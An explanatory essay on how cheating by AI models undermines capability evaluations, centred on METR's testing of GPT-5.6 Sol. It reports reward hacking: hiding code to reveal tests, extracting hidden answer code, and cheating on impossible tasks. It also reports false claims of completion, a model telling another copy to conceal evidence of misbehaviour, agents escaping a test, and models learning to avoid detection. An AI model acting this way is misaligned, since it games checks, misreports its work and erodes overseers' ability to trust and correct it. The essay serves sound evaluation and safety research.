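METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI models, ran into the problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). It tries to estimate a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

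METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored such runs:

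| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts a ten-hour task ten times. It solves the task honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent if the tester leaves those runs out. The ten attempts could therefore suggest a horizon below, above or equal to ten hours. When METR left such runs out, it also had no data at all for several of its most informative long tasks.

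METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It is unclear from the cheating runs whether the model was unable to solve those tasks honestly or had found an easier way to get the score. Code written to expose hidden tests is unlikely to be an honest mistake, although METR believes that a task's wording can affect how often models cheat. METR also saw the model reason a good deal about the test environment, which suggests some awareness of the grader rather than blind habit. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents that had broken out of a different test seemed mainly interested in how the scorer worked.

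But METR's graders were programs, and its staff recognized many of the tricks when they looked. The results are good evidence that the model exploits automated grading, and weaker evidence that it would submit a bad repair because a person would like it. OpenAI also acknowledges cheating in its system card, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026).

METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, since OpenAI's monitoring would probably also catch something worse. It would be more worried about catastrophic misalignment if a future model showed much less of it, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Those incidents are hard to explain as running out of context or as a lack of ability. (OpenAI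 had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says that the review led to no changes in its conclusions.)

### Tasks with no honest solution

Testers can remove some of the doubt about ability by giving a model an impossible task, where the only honest result is a report of failure. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites two companies' own figures for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29 per cent of samples.

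Greenblatt notes that Mythos Preview still cheated on about 20 per cent of impossible tasks after clear instructions not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models. Without such instructions, a model might cheat because it thinks the user wants passing tests at any cost, but that is harder to believe once the user has ruled out cheating. The model could still be predicting what the grader will approve, or it could have a habit of never giving up. Telling it that a person will read every line before giving a score might help distinguish these explanations, since a habit could continue unchanged.

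### Research questions with unpublished answers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computation. Each paper's authors, who knew the subject better than any ordinary supervisor would, then judged the agents' work. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question.

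This design avoids a weakness of many tests with expert judges, because the agents couldn't have read the experts' answers during training. Lack of ability could explain the agents' poor answers without any approval-predicting, since even a model that followed intent perfectly might not know how to answer an open research question. The successful engineering shows that the agents hadn't run out of space or stopped trying altogether, but it doesn't show how hard they tried on the question itself. Greenblatt's impression is that models barely try on conceptual work that no program can check, and a poor answer caused by lack of effort can look much like one caused by lack of ability.

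The agents' own reports would be more informative than their failure. If they openly described the questions as unanswered, that would be evidence that they simply lacked the ability to answer them. If they presented weak results as a breakthrough, it would be more likely that they were seeking apparent success or sincerely misjudging their own work. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may judge an answer harshly because it differs from their own.

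### Which problems developers are likely to fix

Greenblatt gave about a 70 per cent chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45 per cent chance that it would virtually disappear. Both estimates are for tasks about as hard to check as his, and about as difficult for future models as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He thinks similar behaviour is very likely to persist where experts often disagree and where checking an answer may be nearly as difficult as producing it. Companies have a commercial reason to fix unfinished programs because customers complain about them, but they get fewer complaints about a bad research argument that everyone found convincing.

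Within days of the essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and claimed improvements in several of the behaviours. A commenter on the essay tried the model and found that it left fewer tasks partly done. An unfinished task is among the easier problems to notice, so this fits the optimistic part of the forecast without testing the pessimistic part.

Another commenter points out that some work is hard to check only at first. The engineer can't spot the flaw in the random pause today, but customers will complain when they pay twice, and a company could use those complaints in later training. Strategic advice often includes predictions that prove right or wrong within months. Some work, such as a plan for making future AI systems safe, may still be hard to judge after two years.

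### Why success on easier tasks is not enough

A lot of AI safety research is of this last kind. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call it *hard-to-supervise fuzzy* work. It has no clear standard of success, and people make systematic errors when they judge it. Developers might train a model on a related task that is easier to score, called a *training proxy*, and hope the skill carries over.

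For example, the true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The proxy could be to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because developers can score those predictions exactly. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, a model could predict their results perfectly and still design bad experiments. To find out whether the skill carried over, developers would have to judge the new experiments, and they used a proxy because they couldn't judge such experiments reliably.

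Asking people to rate the new work doesn't solve the problem, because their ratings can favour the worse model, as the engineer's did on the hard repairs. Greenblatt saw that ratings from models used as reviewers could also be surprisingly poor guides to real progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better.

Training can also change which errors remain. Suppose a model's research contains 50 errors that reviewers usually catch and 50 that they usually miss, and training on their feedback removes 45 of the first group and five of the second. The work now has half as many errors, but reviewers would usually miss 45 of the 50 that remain. Reviewers would see far fewer errors and might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that they could check less.

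Combining several proxies helps less if they share an assumption. If ten studies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. But if all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, that chance rises to at least 10 per cent. In most fields, later failures would expose such a mistake, but Bowkis and colleagues worry that in AI safety the failure might be the release of a dangerous model.

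Their argument shows that developers can't use results on the easier task to confirm that skills carry over, but it doesn't show that skills fail to carry over. They see two ways forward. One is a theory good enough to predict when skills carry over, and the other is better methods of judging the hard work itself. To test either, they suggest using questions that experts can judge but non-experts can't, or completed research that the model hasn't seen. The experiment with unpublished papers is close to the latter. A proxy that predicted the original authors' verdicts across many such papers would have passed a real test, though only on questions those authors could answer.
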